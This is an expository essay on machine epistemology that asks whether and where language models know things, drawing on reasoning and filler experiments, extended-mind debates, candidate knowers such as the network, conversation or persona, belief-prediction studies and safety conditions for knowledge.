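The game of twenty questions gives weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues asked models to imagine an object, then asked up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or longer than a pencil. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. But when the researchers named the object again in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158. Most of the failures therefore probably come from mistakes in comparing things, which would happen even if the model had an object in mind.

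### When writing helps a model remember

Written reasoning also helps with questions that need no calculation and no secret. Calderon and colleagues found that it helps a model recover many facts that it encodes but can't recall directly, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the parameters, and asked them 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Nearly all the questions ask for a single fact. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to be right at least once in up to 100 attempts, and multi-step questions didn't clearly gain more than simple ones.

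One possible reason is that extra text lets the network do more computation, whatever the text is about. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

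With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent, so filler accounted for most of the improvement on single attempts. Over many attempts, filler never matched real reasoning. In one case, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. After a page of "Let me think." it gave the right year, 2018. That page didn't contain the year, so the answer must have come from the model's parameters.

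Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps. The filler is the same whatever the network computes, so it can't carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom. Gekhman and colleagues' description of filler as a way around the depth limit therefore isn't quite right. The extra computation can plausibly help a model search for a date, but it can't replace the written steps of a calculation too long for one pass.

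The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed anything that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest. This worked better than filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered Jitari Malla. Its written reasoning went through the kings in order, and when the researchers gave it that list without the statement about the tenth king, it correctly named Birendra. With filler, it named the seventh king. They call this factual priming, by analogy with how one memory brings up another in people.

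A model can also prime itself with facts it has made up. The researchers had the same model use web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were right when all the facts were correct, but only 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions could produce both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference remained, though it appears to be smaller. This is still a correlation, because the researchers did not insert the false facts themselves, but it is what we would expect if the model relies on what it has written.

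The text a model writes can help it recall a fact without looking like good reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that a model might recall Australia's capital, Canberra, more easily after going through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. In their tests on trivia questions, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2 to 60.1 percent. After further training that rewarded only its final answers, the model scored 70 percent. Its reasoning became slightly longer but no better as far as the researchers could tell, and on many of the questions it newly got right, it came up with the answer sooner.

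Writing can therefore bring back a fact that the model had already stored, as it did with the king of Nepal, but it can also produce a result that wasn't there before. The argument for the output view works only when writing produces a new result.

### Knowing and being able to find out

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes between having a belief and being disposed to form one. Most people believe that Paris is in France even while they are washing the dishes, because they have the belief stored and can retrieve it. There are many other things they don't yet believe but would if the question came up. Audi compares a stored belief to information in a computer's memory that isn't on the screen, and a disposition to believe to a sum that the computer would display only after doing the addition.

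A shopkeeper who is good at multiplying on paper but has never worked out 299 × 89 doesn't know the answer, though she can find it. She writes 2,691 for 299 × 9 and 23,920 for 299 × 80, adds them to get 26,611, and now knows the answer. If being able to find out were enough for knowing, she would already have known the product of every pair of numbers she had the patience to multiply, and she would have had no reason to work this one out on paper.

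Models are in the same position with long products. Their parameters give them a method and the times tables, which amount to an ability to find out the answer. This counts against the generous version of the storage view, on which a model knows whatever its stored method would yield. The access view also has a problem if "suitably asked" allows unlimited working, because a model would then know the answer to any problem it could solve in a week. Requiring the model to retrieve the answer rather than work it out could fix this, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

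Audi's distinction doesn't make writing essential, however. The shopkeeper might notice that 299 × 89 is 300 × 89 minus 89, work it out in her head, and know the answer before she wrote anything. Similarly, a model that can multiply two three-digit numbers in a single pass has worked out at least the next part of the answer before the sampler picks a token. The distinction depends on when the result is worked out, which in a long calculation is usually during the writing, because the model has no other way to reach it.

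The premise about lasting states also matters here, because knowledge can be brief. A traveller who looks at the departure board, walks to platform 9 and has forgotten the number by the time the train leaves did know the platform. It is still reasonable to deny that a model knows a number just because the number passed through one layer on the way to something else. But if a state has to last only long enough to guide what comes next, the planned "rabbit" lasted long enough. Requiring the state to survive the conversation would often rule out the text too, since the next conversation starts without it.

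### Otto's notebook

Suppose the model has written 26,611, and the number is in its context. One could think of the text as part of what knows the product, or as a tool that the network uses, like the shopkeeper's sheet of paper. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some tools are part of the mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks in the notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga wants to see the exhibition too, and remembers where the museum is. She believed that it was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

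Clark and Chalmers count written notes as part of someone's mind only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. Otto rarely acts on matters the notebook covers without checking it, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, and it is there because he accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this past acceptance is necessary.

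A model's context meets the conditions about use better than Otto's notebook does, because Otto can forget to look in his notebook, while a model can't produce a token without processing its context. The evidence on trust is mixed. The results on invented facts suggest that models often rely on what they have written. But models also correct their own reasoning, and Slocum and colleagues found that they often abandon claims from their instructions when someone challenges those claims.

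The condition about past acceptance is the most problematic. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a list they had compiled, and the model used the list. The activations depend on which words are in the context, not on who put them there, so the network processes its own notes and identical text from someone else in the same way. If past acceptance is necessary, 26,611 counts as the model's own belief only because of how the number got into the context. If it isn't, everything in the context that the model would rely on counts, including what the user has typed.

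Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole approach. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), they argue that something can be closely connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. To illustrate the mistake, they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They also hold that mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean.

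The filler experiment gives some support to the point about coupling. A page of "Let me think." was closely connected to the recall of a date, and removing it would have changed the answer, but the page contained no part of the thought. Long multiplication is a better case for Clark and Chalmers, because the digits themselves carry the result from one pass to the next. The point about meaning is harder to apply, because there is dispute over whether a network's activations have meaning in their own right. If they don't, Adams and Aizawa would have to conclude that nothing in the system thinks.

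Robert Rupert objects in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) that notebooks don't behave like memory. For example, someone who has learned to pair one word with another finds it harder to learn a new partner for the first word, but nothing like this happens when Otto writes in his notebook. Rupert thinks it is simpler to say that the mind stays in the head and relies heavily on things outside it. Similarly, a language model's parameters and context behave like different kinds of memory. Berglund and colleagues found that models often can't reverse a fact they learned in training, but can easily reverse the same sentence when it is in their context.

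But that kind of difference doesn't mean the context is outside the mind, since people's working memory also behaves differently from their long-term memory, and both are part of their minds. The context is arguably closer to working memory than to a notebook, because Otto can think without his notebook but a model with no text has nothing to work on. Rupert's simpler description is still possible, though, because one can explain everything the model does by saying that a network reads and writes text, without adding that the text is part of a mind.

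Both sides can agree that the model didn't know the product before calculating it. They disagree about how long the knowledge lasts. If the text is part of the knower, the model still knows that 299 × 89 is 26,611 while the conversation sits idle on a server. If the text is a tool, the network knows the product only while it is processing the text. The rest of the time, the text is just a record, like the shopkeeper's sheet of paper after she has forgotten what was on it.

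## Whether the knower is the network, the conversation or the character

How long a piece of knowledge lasts depends on what has it. The knower is rarely in doubt with people, but it is with a chatbot, because one network carries on a huge number of conversations at once, on computers in different cities, and can play a different character in each.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the spare key to her shed is under the blue flowerpot. This is true, and nothing in the training data mentions it. Twenty messages later, she asks for a note to the neighbour who will water her plants, and the chatbot writes that the key is under the blue flowerpot. If something here knows where the key is, it could be the network, the conversation or the character.

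| Candidate | When it starts to know about the key | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Never, because its parameters don't change | Doesn't apply |
| One computer that runs the network | When it processes the message | When the conversation moves to another computer |
| A single pass through the network | As it runs | Milliseconds later |
| This network running this conversation (a "virtual instance") | When it processes the message | When the conversation ends or another network takes over |
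| The conversation, whichever network runs it (a "thread") | When a network processes the message | When the conversation ends |
| The character in this conversation | When the network processes the message, or when the character next speaks | When the conversation ends or the character changes |
| The whole product, with its saved notes | When it processes the message | When both the conversation and the note are gone |

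### What it takes to believe something

Most definitions of knowledge require belief, so a theory of belief can rule out some candidates for the knower. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, sort the main theories by how much they require of a believer's internal workings.

Representationalism, the most demanding view, holds that believing the key is under the flowerpot means having an internal state that represents that fact and functions as a belief, for instance by combining with goals to produce action. Testing for such states requires looking inside the network, as with Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements.

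Dispositionalism defines belief by tendencies alone. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The chatbot would count as a believer if it would write the note, answer no when someone asks whether the key is in the kitchen, and mention the key when the user says she is throwing out her old flowerpots. Eric Schwitzgebel adds a tendency to have certain conscious experiences. In his version, a chatbot that behaved in all the right ways but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline believer.

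According to interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system believes something if treating it as a rational agent with that belief makes good sense of its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots, and require that the beliefs and desires an observer attributes to a system predict its actions well enough. For interpretationists, patterns in the behaviour as a whole are enough, and no particular internal state has to correspond to the belief, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

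In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that nobody needs to choose a theory first. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. This reverses the usual order, in which belief comes first and knowledge needs something more. They present these steps as evidence, not as a definition. Similarly, finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent.

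Cappelen and Dever also argue that if right answers didn't come from knowledge, they would look like an unexplained fluke. But a pocket calculator gets its sums right every time, which is neither a fluke nor a sign that it knows arithmetic. They can reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions or correct itself when challenged, but then the argument rests on their opening observation, which sceptics dispute. The argument also rules out none of the candidates for the knower, since "anything that answers" could be the network, the conversation or the product.

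### The network, the computer and the single pass

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the thing a user talks to as a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs". He uses the prefix to talk about how a system behaves without settling whether its beliefs are real. He argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the network or the hardware.

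Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons for rejecting the network as the knower. First, the network is, strictly speaking, a mathematical function, which exists whether or not anyone runs it. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation. Third, it behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no single set of beliefs fits it.

The second reason settles the case of the shed key. Before the user typed anything, the network would already have written "flowerpot" after a text that put the key under a flowerpot, and "doormat" after a text that put it under a doormat. A tendency to repeat whatever the text contains isn't knowledge of where the key is. But this reason doesn't apply to facts from training. Nothing has to change for the network to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and when an answer comes up in nearly every conversation,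 it is natural to credit it to the network those conversations share. The storage view therefore fits the network best, though it doesn't help explain the case of the key.

The hardware is a poor candidate for the knower. One reply in a conversation may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations in parallel. If a server knew about the key, it would also know the private business of dozens of strangers, and it would lose track of the key when another server handled the next message.

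The smallest candidate for the knower is a single pass through the network. Sloan (2026), in *Where is it like to be a language model?*, argues that everything around the pass, including the loop that adds each new token to the text, is an ordinary computer program with nothing mysterious about it. A single pass is also useful alone, since people would still consult a model that could give only one-token answers. On this view, a few dozen passes produce the note to the neighbour, and each takes in the whole conversation within milliseconds.

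According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks the only plausible conscious subjects here are single passes and physical implementations. He argues that too little connects one pass to the next for anything to last through a conversation. Only the transcript and the similarity of the weights carry over, he says, so the user's lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

### The conversation

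Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because each pass draws on the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a pass with 100 tokens before it can draw on 64,000 channels (8 for each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They argue that some of what carries over is like a belief or an intention, such as the planned "rabbit" in the couplet about the carrot.

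Beckmann and Butlin's claim that these connections are richer than the transcript could allow needs care, because the text and the weights together determine everything in the cache. Birch's list of what carries over is therefore complete, in that continuing the conversation requires nothing else. But Beckmann and Butlin are right that a running conversation contains states that represent earlier content and steer what comes next. For a representationalist, those states are what count, so the running conversation is the best candidate for knowing about the key.

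Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a product switches networks partway through a conversation, for example by handing a hard question to a slower model. The new network can't use the old cache, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and build its own. Chalmers favours the thread, which survives the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one mind has replaced another. They suggest that if the switch came after "His hunger", the new network might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

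This dispute matters very little for the shed key. An unwritten plan can disappear in the switch, but the sentence about the flowerpot is in the transcript, so the new network will write the same note. Even if the new network is a new mind, it finds out where the key is straight away. This fits the output view, because what is in the text survives the switch.

### The character

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on how a model is run and mostly sidesteps the question of what people are interacting with. Many users would say they are talking to someone in particular, such as Claude.

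In role-play accounts, which Shanahan helped develop, the network is a simulator that can play a vast range of characters, including the helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin read this as a possible reason to deny that there is any individual here, since the simulator is too unlike a mind and the characters are too short-lived. They report that Shanahan later suggested a chatbot's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

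Even if the assistant is a character, we still have to ask whether whatever is playing it knows things. Sherlock Holmes knows his own address only in the stories, but the assistant's information about the shed key is correct, and the neighbour can use it to open a real shed. To tell the audience where a real key is, an actor playing a butler must remember where it is.

Beckmann and Butlin think some characters are stable, and they reserve the word "persona" for a lasting profile of beliefs, values and traits that the network can return to. Part of their evidence is a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. A few directions captured most of the differences between roles. Four accounted for 70 percent of the variation in one model, though another needed 19. In all three models,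 the direction that captured the most variation ran from roles similar to the trained assistant to strange ones such as demons and nomads.

In a small experiment, researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the chatbot had drifted into a character that says it is conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it answered each time that it was a ghost in the machine. They then altered the cached keys and values for the chatbot's earlier words, pushing them towards the ordinary assistant without changing the text. This time, it answered all ten times that it was a language model. So the network gets its character at least partly from its earlier activations, as well as from the words.

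These findings support two further candidates. One is that each stretch of a conversation in a single persona is a separate mind. If the assistant drifted into the ghostly character after hearing about the key, the ghost would already know where the key was when it began to exist, from something the user had told a different mind. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is a real problem for the view. Their other small experiment adds a complication, because the persona seems to be inactive while the network processes the user's words. The character who is supposed to learn from the user's sentence about the flowerpot would then be inactive when it arrives. They prefer to say that the character is still there, because the network is ready to return to it.

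On the other proposal, every appearance of the same persona, across all its conversations, belongs to one mind. This mind could believe one user's account of a recent event in one conversation and a contradictory account in another. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who has forgotten where a key is no longer knows where it is. The assistant would know about the key in the user's conversation and, at the same moment, be unable to tell her husband in his. The obvious description is that it knows in one conversation and not in the other, which makes the conversation the knower.

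The evidence is mixed on whether changing a model's character changes what it takes to be true. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which the activations that mark a claim as true depended on the persona, and another in which convincing historical roles left such activations largely unchanged. If the second result holds generally, a chatbot that plays Charles Darwin and denies having heard of DNA is like an actor in that role, who still knows what DNA is.

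### The whole product

Many chatbots can also search the web and save notes between conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most fully developed case for treating such a system as the believer. They discuss the simulated residents of a small town called Smallville, each of which is a language model with a file of written memories. The software stores what the resident observes, picks out the memories that seem important and relevant, and gives them to the model to plan the day. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the neighbours and asked what they would like to do. They think the best candidate for a resident's belief is a sentence in its memory file, because the software gives that sentence the role that a belief plays in a person.

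By the same reasoning, a chatbot that saves the note "The shed key is under the blue flowerpot" would still know this next month, in a new conversation. It would stop knowing this if someone deleted the note, or arguably if the file grew so large that the software no longer retrieved it. In the second case, the note would resemble a fact that a network encodes but can't recall. Otherwise, the note works like Otto's notebook.

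A search tool adds less to what a product knows than a saved note does. A product that can look up a museum's opening hours doesn't know them before it searches, just as the shopkeeper doesn't know the answer before doing the multiplication.

### Predicting answers from one degree of belief

Researchers can test Goldstein and Lederman's condition. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number representing how strongly a model believes a claim predicts its answers to differently framed questions about that claim.

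They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They used 16 prompts for each case. Three asked how likely the outcome was, and 13 asked for a decision. One decision prompt was open, for example asking whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used three framings with equivalent stakes: act if the probability is above some threshold, weigh how bad a miss would be against how bad a false alarm would be, or take a bet.

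Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 15 percent chance of kidney disease. It should recommend screening if the threshold is 10 percent, but not if it is 20 percent. It should accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, since the average gain is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.5 points. It should decline if the prize is 4 points, because it would lose 0.25 points on average.

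Smolin and Wilder never observe the degree of belief *z* directly. They infer it from some of the answers, assuming that it affects each yes-or-no decision *a* in a simple way:

$$\log\frac{P(a=\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(a=\text{no}\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

The numbers *α* and *β* describe how the model treats one prompt, and the researchers estimate them from other cases. *β* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such limits, the test would be too easy to pass, because a single number put through a complicated enough formula can reproduce almost any behaviour.

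The researchers then inferred *z* for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa. For the strongest models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. In the strongest models, the probability the model stated when asked had over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive power.

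For an interpretationist, this is close to direct evidence that strong models have beliefs about such cases. The 16 prompts were separate requests, so the belief that predicts the answers belongs to the network when it is given a certain description of a patient or a game, rather than to any one conversation.

A second experiment complicates this. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. The same network, given the same evidence, reached different views when it reasoned in different words. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same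 piece were usually better predictors. So some of the belief seems to belong to the network and some to the conversation. But the share of variation doesn't measure how far apart the views were, because the total variation may have been small.

### Why a representationalist may be unmoved

A spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold would easily pass Smolin and Wilder's test. That one number would predict all its decisions, but hardly anyone would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. Dennett's answer is that we should attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as an artefact does. For the spreadsheet, the formula is the better explanation. Nobody has such a formula for a large network, so belief may be the best explanation available, but a representationalist will want to know what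 is happening inside the network before agreeing.

All 16 prompts also told the model to reason before it answered. It could have worked out a new estimate each time and reached similar figures because it had the same facts and reasoned in the same way. Its answers would then be consistent without any state lasting from one to the next. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

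Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs in a network's activations are too fragile, and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder's results reduce that doubt, at least for decisions about yes-or-no matters. They don't show that the models know anything, because a model could be perfectly predictable and wrong about every patient.

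### When the answer changes with the prompt

Millière and Buckner describe the common objection that models lack stable beliefs because their answers change with the wording of the prompt. Smolin and Wilder found this sensitivity in the weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Such effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. People also respond to framing, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about children, who contradict themselves and invent things but obviously have minds.

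When a model's answers differ between conversations, it helps to ask why. A chatbot should give two users different answers if one has put the key under a flowerpot and the other under a doormat. But if it gives different answers about kidney disease because one question mentions points and the other mentions costs, that counts against a stable belief, whether the believer is supposed to be the network, the conversation or the character. Treating each conversation as a new believer would remove the contradiction, but then no inconsistency between conversations could ever count against a model.

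Instability is also a bigger problem for knowledge than for belief. Suppose the user misremembers and writes, "Didn't I tell you it was the green flowerpot?" The chatbot might point out that she wrote blue, or it might back down, as many of the models that Slocum and colleagues challenged did, and change the note. A chatbot that would give in so easily might still have believed that the key was under the blue flowerpot, but on the access view it is doubtful whether the chatbot knew this.

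## When a correct answer is more than luck

If the chatbot would have changed the blue flowerpot to green at the first hint of doubt, the neighbour's note was right partly by luck. A lucky answer isn't knowledge, just as William's guess about the coin wasn't, but it is harder to say what makes an answer lucky.

### The stopped clock

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it reads noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. This person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but still doesn't know the time.

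Reliabilism explains such cases by looking at how the belief came about. Alvin Goldman, who set out the best-known version in 1979, held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of true beliefs is vague but well above half. Reliable processes include eyesight, memory and careful reasoning, but not hunches or wishful thinking.

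Russell's character, though, was both reading a clock, which is a reliable process, and reading a stopped clock, which isn't. Similarly, a chatbot that names Australia's capital is answering a question, recalling a capital city, and responding to one exact wording at one temperature setting. Each description may come with a different success rate, and reliabilists need a way to choose between them. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

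The safety condition instead requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong. Russell's character could easily have been wrong, by looking at the clock a few minutes earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three philosophers' versions of the condition. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no false belief in any situation close to the actual one. Duncan Pritchard allows none in the very closest situations and a few in those slightly further away. Williamson also warns against using the condition as a mechanical test for knowledge, because which situations count as close depends partly on whether we would call the case knowledge.

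### Ways an answer could have been wrong

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The smallest change is to run the same question again with only the sampler's random number changed. If the chatbot could easily have written "Sydney" on that run, its correct answer looks lucky.

But passing this test proves little. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 51 percent and "Sydney" 49 percent will write "Canberra" every time, even though it barely favours the right answer. Rewording the question can expose the problem, because a different phrasing may make "Sydney" more probable.

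A model could pass both tests by answering "Canberra" to any question about an Australian city. To catch this, a tester has to ask a similar question with a different right answer, such as which city is the largest. Arithmetic needs this kind of test most. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The person ends up believing the first, which is true and could never have been false, so the belief is trivially safe if only that equation counts. The belief is still lucky, because the same method could easily have led the person to believe the second equation, which is false.

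A person can know something even if they would get it wrong under very different conditions. Williamson holds that someone who sees a pencil on a desk from close up knows it is there, even though they would make mistakes about it from far away. Likewise, a model that gets a country's capital wrong when the question follows a hundred pages of irrelevant text may still know it when asked plainly.

Failing to answer isn't an error. A man who sees a car coming knows it is coming, even if he might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. So a model that answers "Canberra" eight times out of ten and otherwise says it isn't sure does better on safety than one that answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once.

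For a model, then, the condition might look like this:

$$\text{a true answer is safe} \iff w(v) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } v \in V$$

Here *V* is the set of nearby ways of asking the question (including the original), *w(v)* is the share of tries at *v* that give a false answer, and *ε* is the tolerated risk. Most of the disagreement is about what belongs in *V* and whether *ε* can be above zero.

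### Two models that score 90 percent

An erratic model might have a 90 percent chance of being right on each independent try at any question, while a steady model is always right on the same 90 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest. If *p* is a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, its expected score on single tries is the average of *p* over all the questions, which is 90 percent for both models. The expected share of questions it gets right eight times out of eight is the average of *p*⁸, which is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, for the erratic model and 90 percent for the steady one.

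| Model | One try | At least one of eight right | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If repeated tries count and a one-in-ten risk is too high, none of the erratic model's true answers are safe. Even on the 43 percent of questions where all eight tries were right, a ninth would still have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. All the steady model's true answers are safe against repetition, though its score doesn't show whether they would stay correct if the questions were reworded.

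The steady model's mistakes may still cast doubt on its other answers. In a well-known example, Henry drives through an area full of fake barns, points to the only real one, and says "That's a barn." He is right, but most philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could so easily have pointed at a fake. The steady model might similarly get nine capitals in ten right and state the wrong one just as firmly. Sosa's version of safety concerns only the belief in question, so "Canberra" still counts as safe. Williamson and Pritchard also count errors about other things if the believer reached them in the same way. If the model misses only capitals that its training data hardly mentions, we can reasonably say that it reached "Canberra" differently, but if its mistakes follow no pattern, it is more like Henry.

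The ranking reverses if software asks each question nine times and takes the majority answer. The erratic model's majority answer is right 99.9 percent of the time, while the steady model stays at 90 percent because it repeats its mistakes. Gemma's thousand failed attempts at the Volvo question were repeated mistakes of this kind. So a product that takes votes could give safe answers even though no single answer from its network is safe.

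### A risk that never reaches zero

It is hard to accept that any risk of error, however small, makes an answer unsafe. Sampled answers always carry some risk, so no chatbot that samples would know anything, and switching it to greedy decoding would give it knowledge without changing its parameters.

The same problem comes up for people's beliefs about the future. Most of us would say that a veteran police officer knows his new partner won't disarm a mugger by firing a bullet down the barrel of the mugger's gun, although there is a tiny chance of it. Yet we hesitate to say that someone knows their lottery ticket will lose, even though that is more certain than the partner failing to make the shot. One response is that an error counts as close only if its chance is high. But small risks add up, so a chatbot's biography containing 100 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, has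 only a 37 percent chance of being entirely true.

Williamson replies that safety isn't a matter of probability. If a man is safe from being shot by each person who might shoot him, he is safe from being shot. This wouldn't follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", because many small risks can add up to a large one. His argument seems right about the ordinary word "safe", but it gives no way to decide which of the sampler's possible draws are close.

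A better defence of the chatbot is to separate false beliefs from slips. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might occasionally say "Sydney" by mistake, and nobody would conclude that they never knew it. If belief means high confidence compared with the alternatives, as Fierro and colleagues suggest, a model that gives Canberra a probability of 99.99 percent and happens to draw "Sydney" has made the same kind of slip. A probability of 55 percent would be too low for the error to count as one. This defence doesn't work on the output view, because on that view there is no knowledge behind the text for a slip to misreport.

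### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November, measures how far real models fall short of consistency. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

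The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When a family of questions counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated runs and variations, these five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. When a single success was enough, all five scored 100 percent, so unlike the steady model, none of them failed any family every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

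These figures would probably be higher for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also measure seeing more than recalling facts, since visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The test scores models on consistently correct output, so a model that sometimes declined to answer would lose marks, even though declining doesn't make its other answers unsafe.

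Williamson gives the example of someone who looks at a tree and judges its height to the nearest inch. Even if the figure is right, they don't know the height, because they could easily have given the same figure for a tree one inch taller. A model that counts four mugs correctly but miscounts in a nearly identical picture is in much the same position. The best models, though, showed no such failures in most families.

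### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such answers to both stages of training. A model that writes only true birthdays must in effect be able to tell true birthdays from false ones. So they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and use the model's own probability for each statement to sort them. With some correction terms left out, the result is:

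$$\text{rate of errors in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of errors in sorting}$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives a rough minimum for the model's error rate on them. If that share is 20 percent, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. The minimum error rate assumes that the model's probabilities match the statistics of its training text reasonably well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never make such errors.

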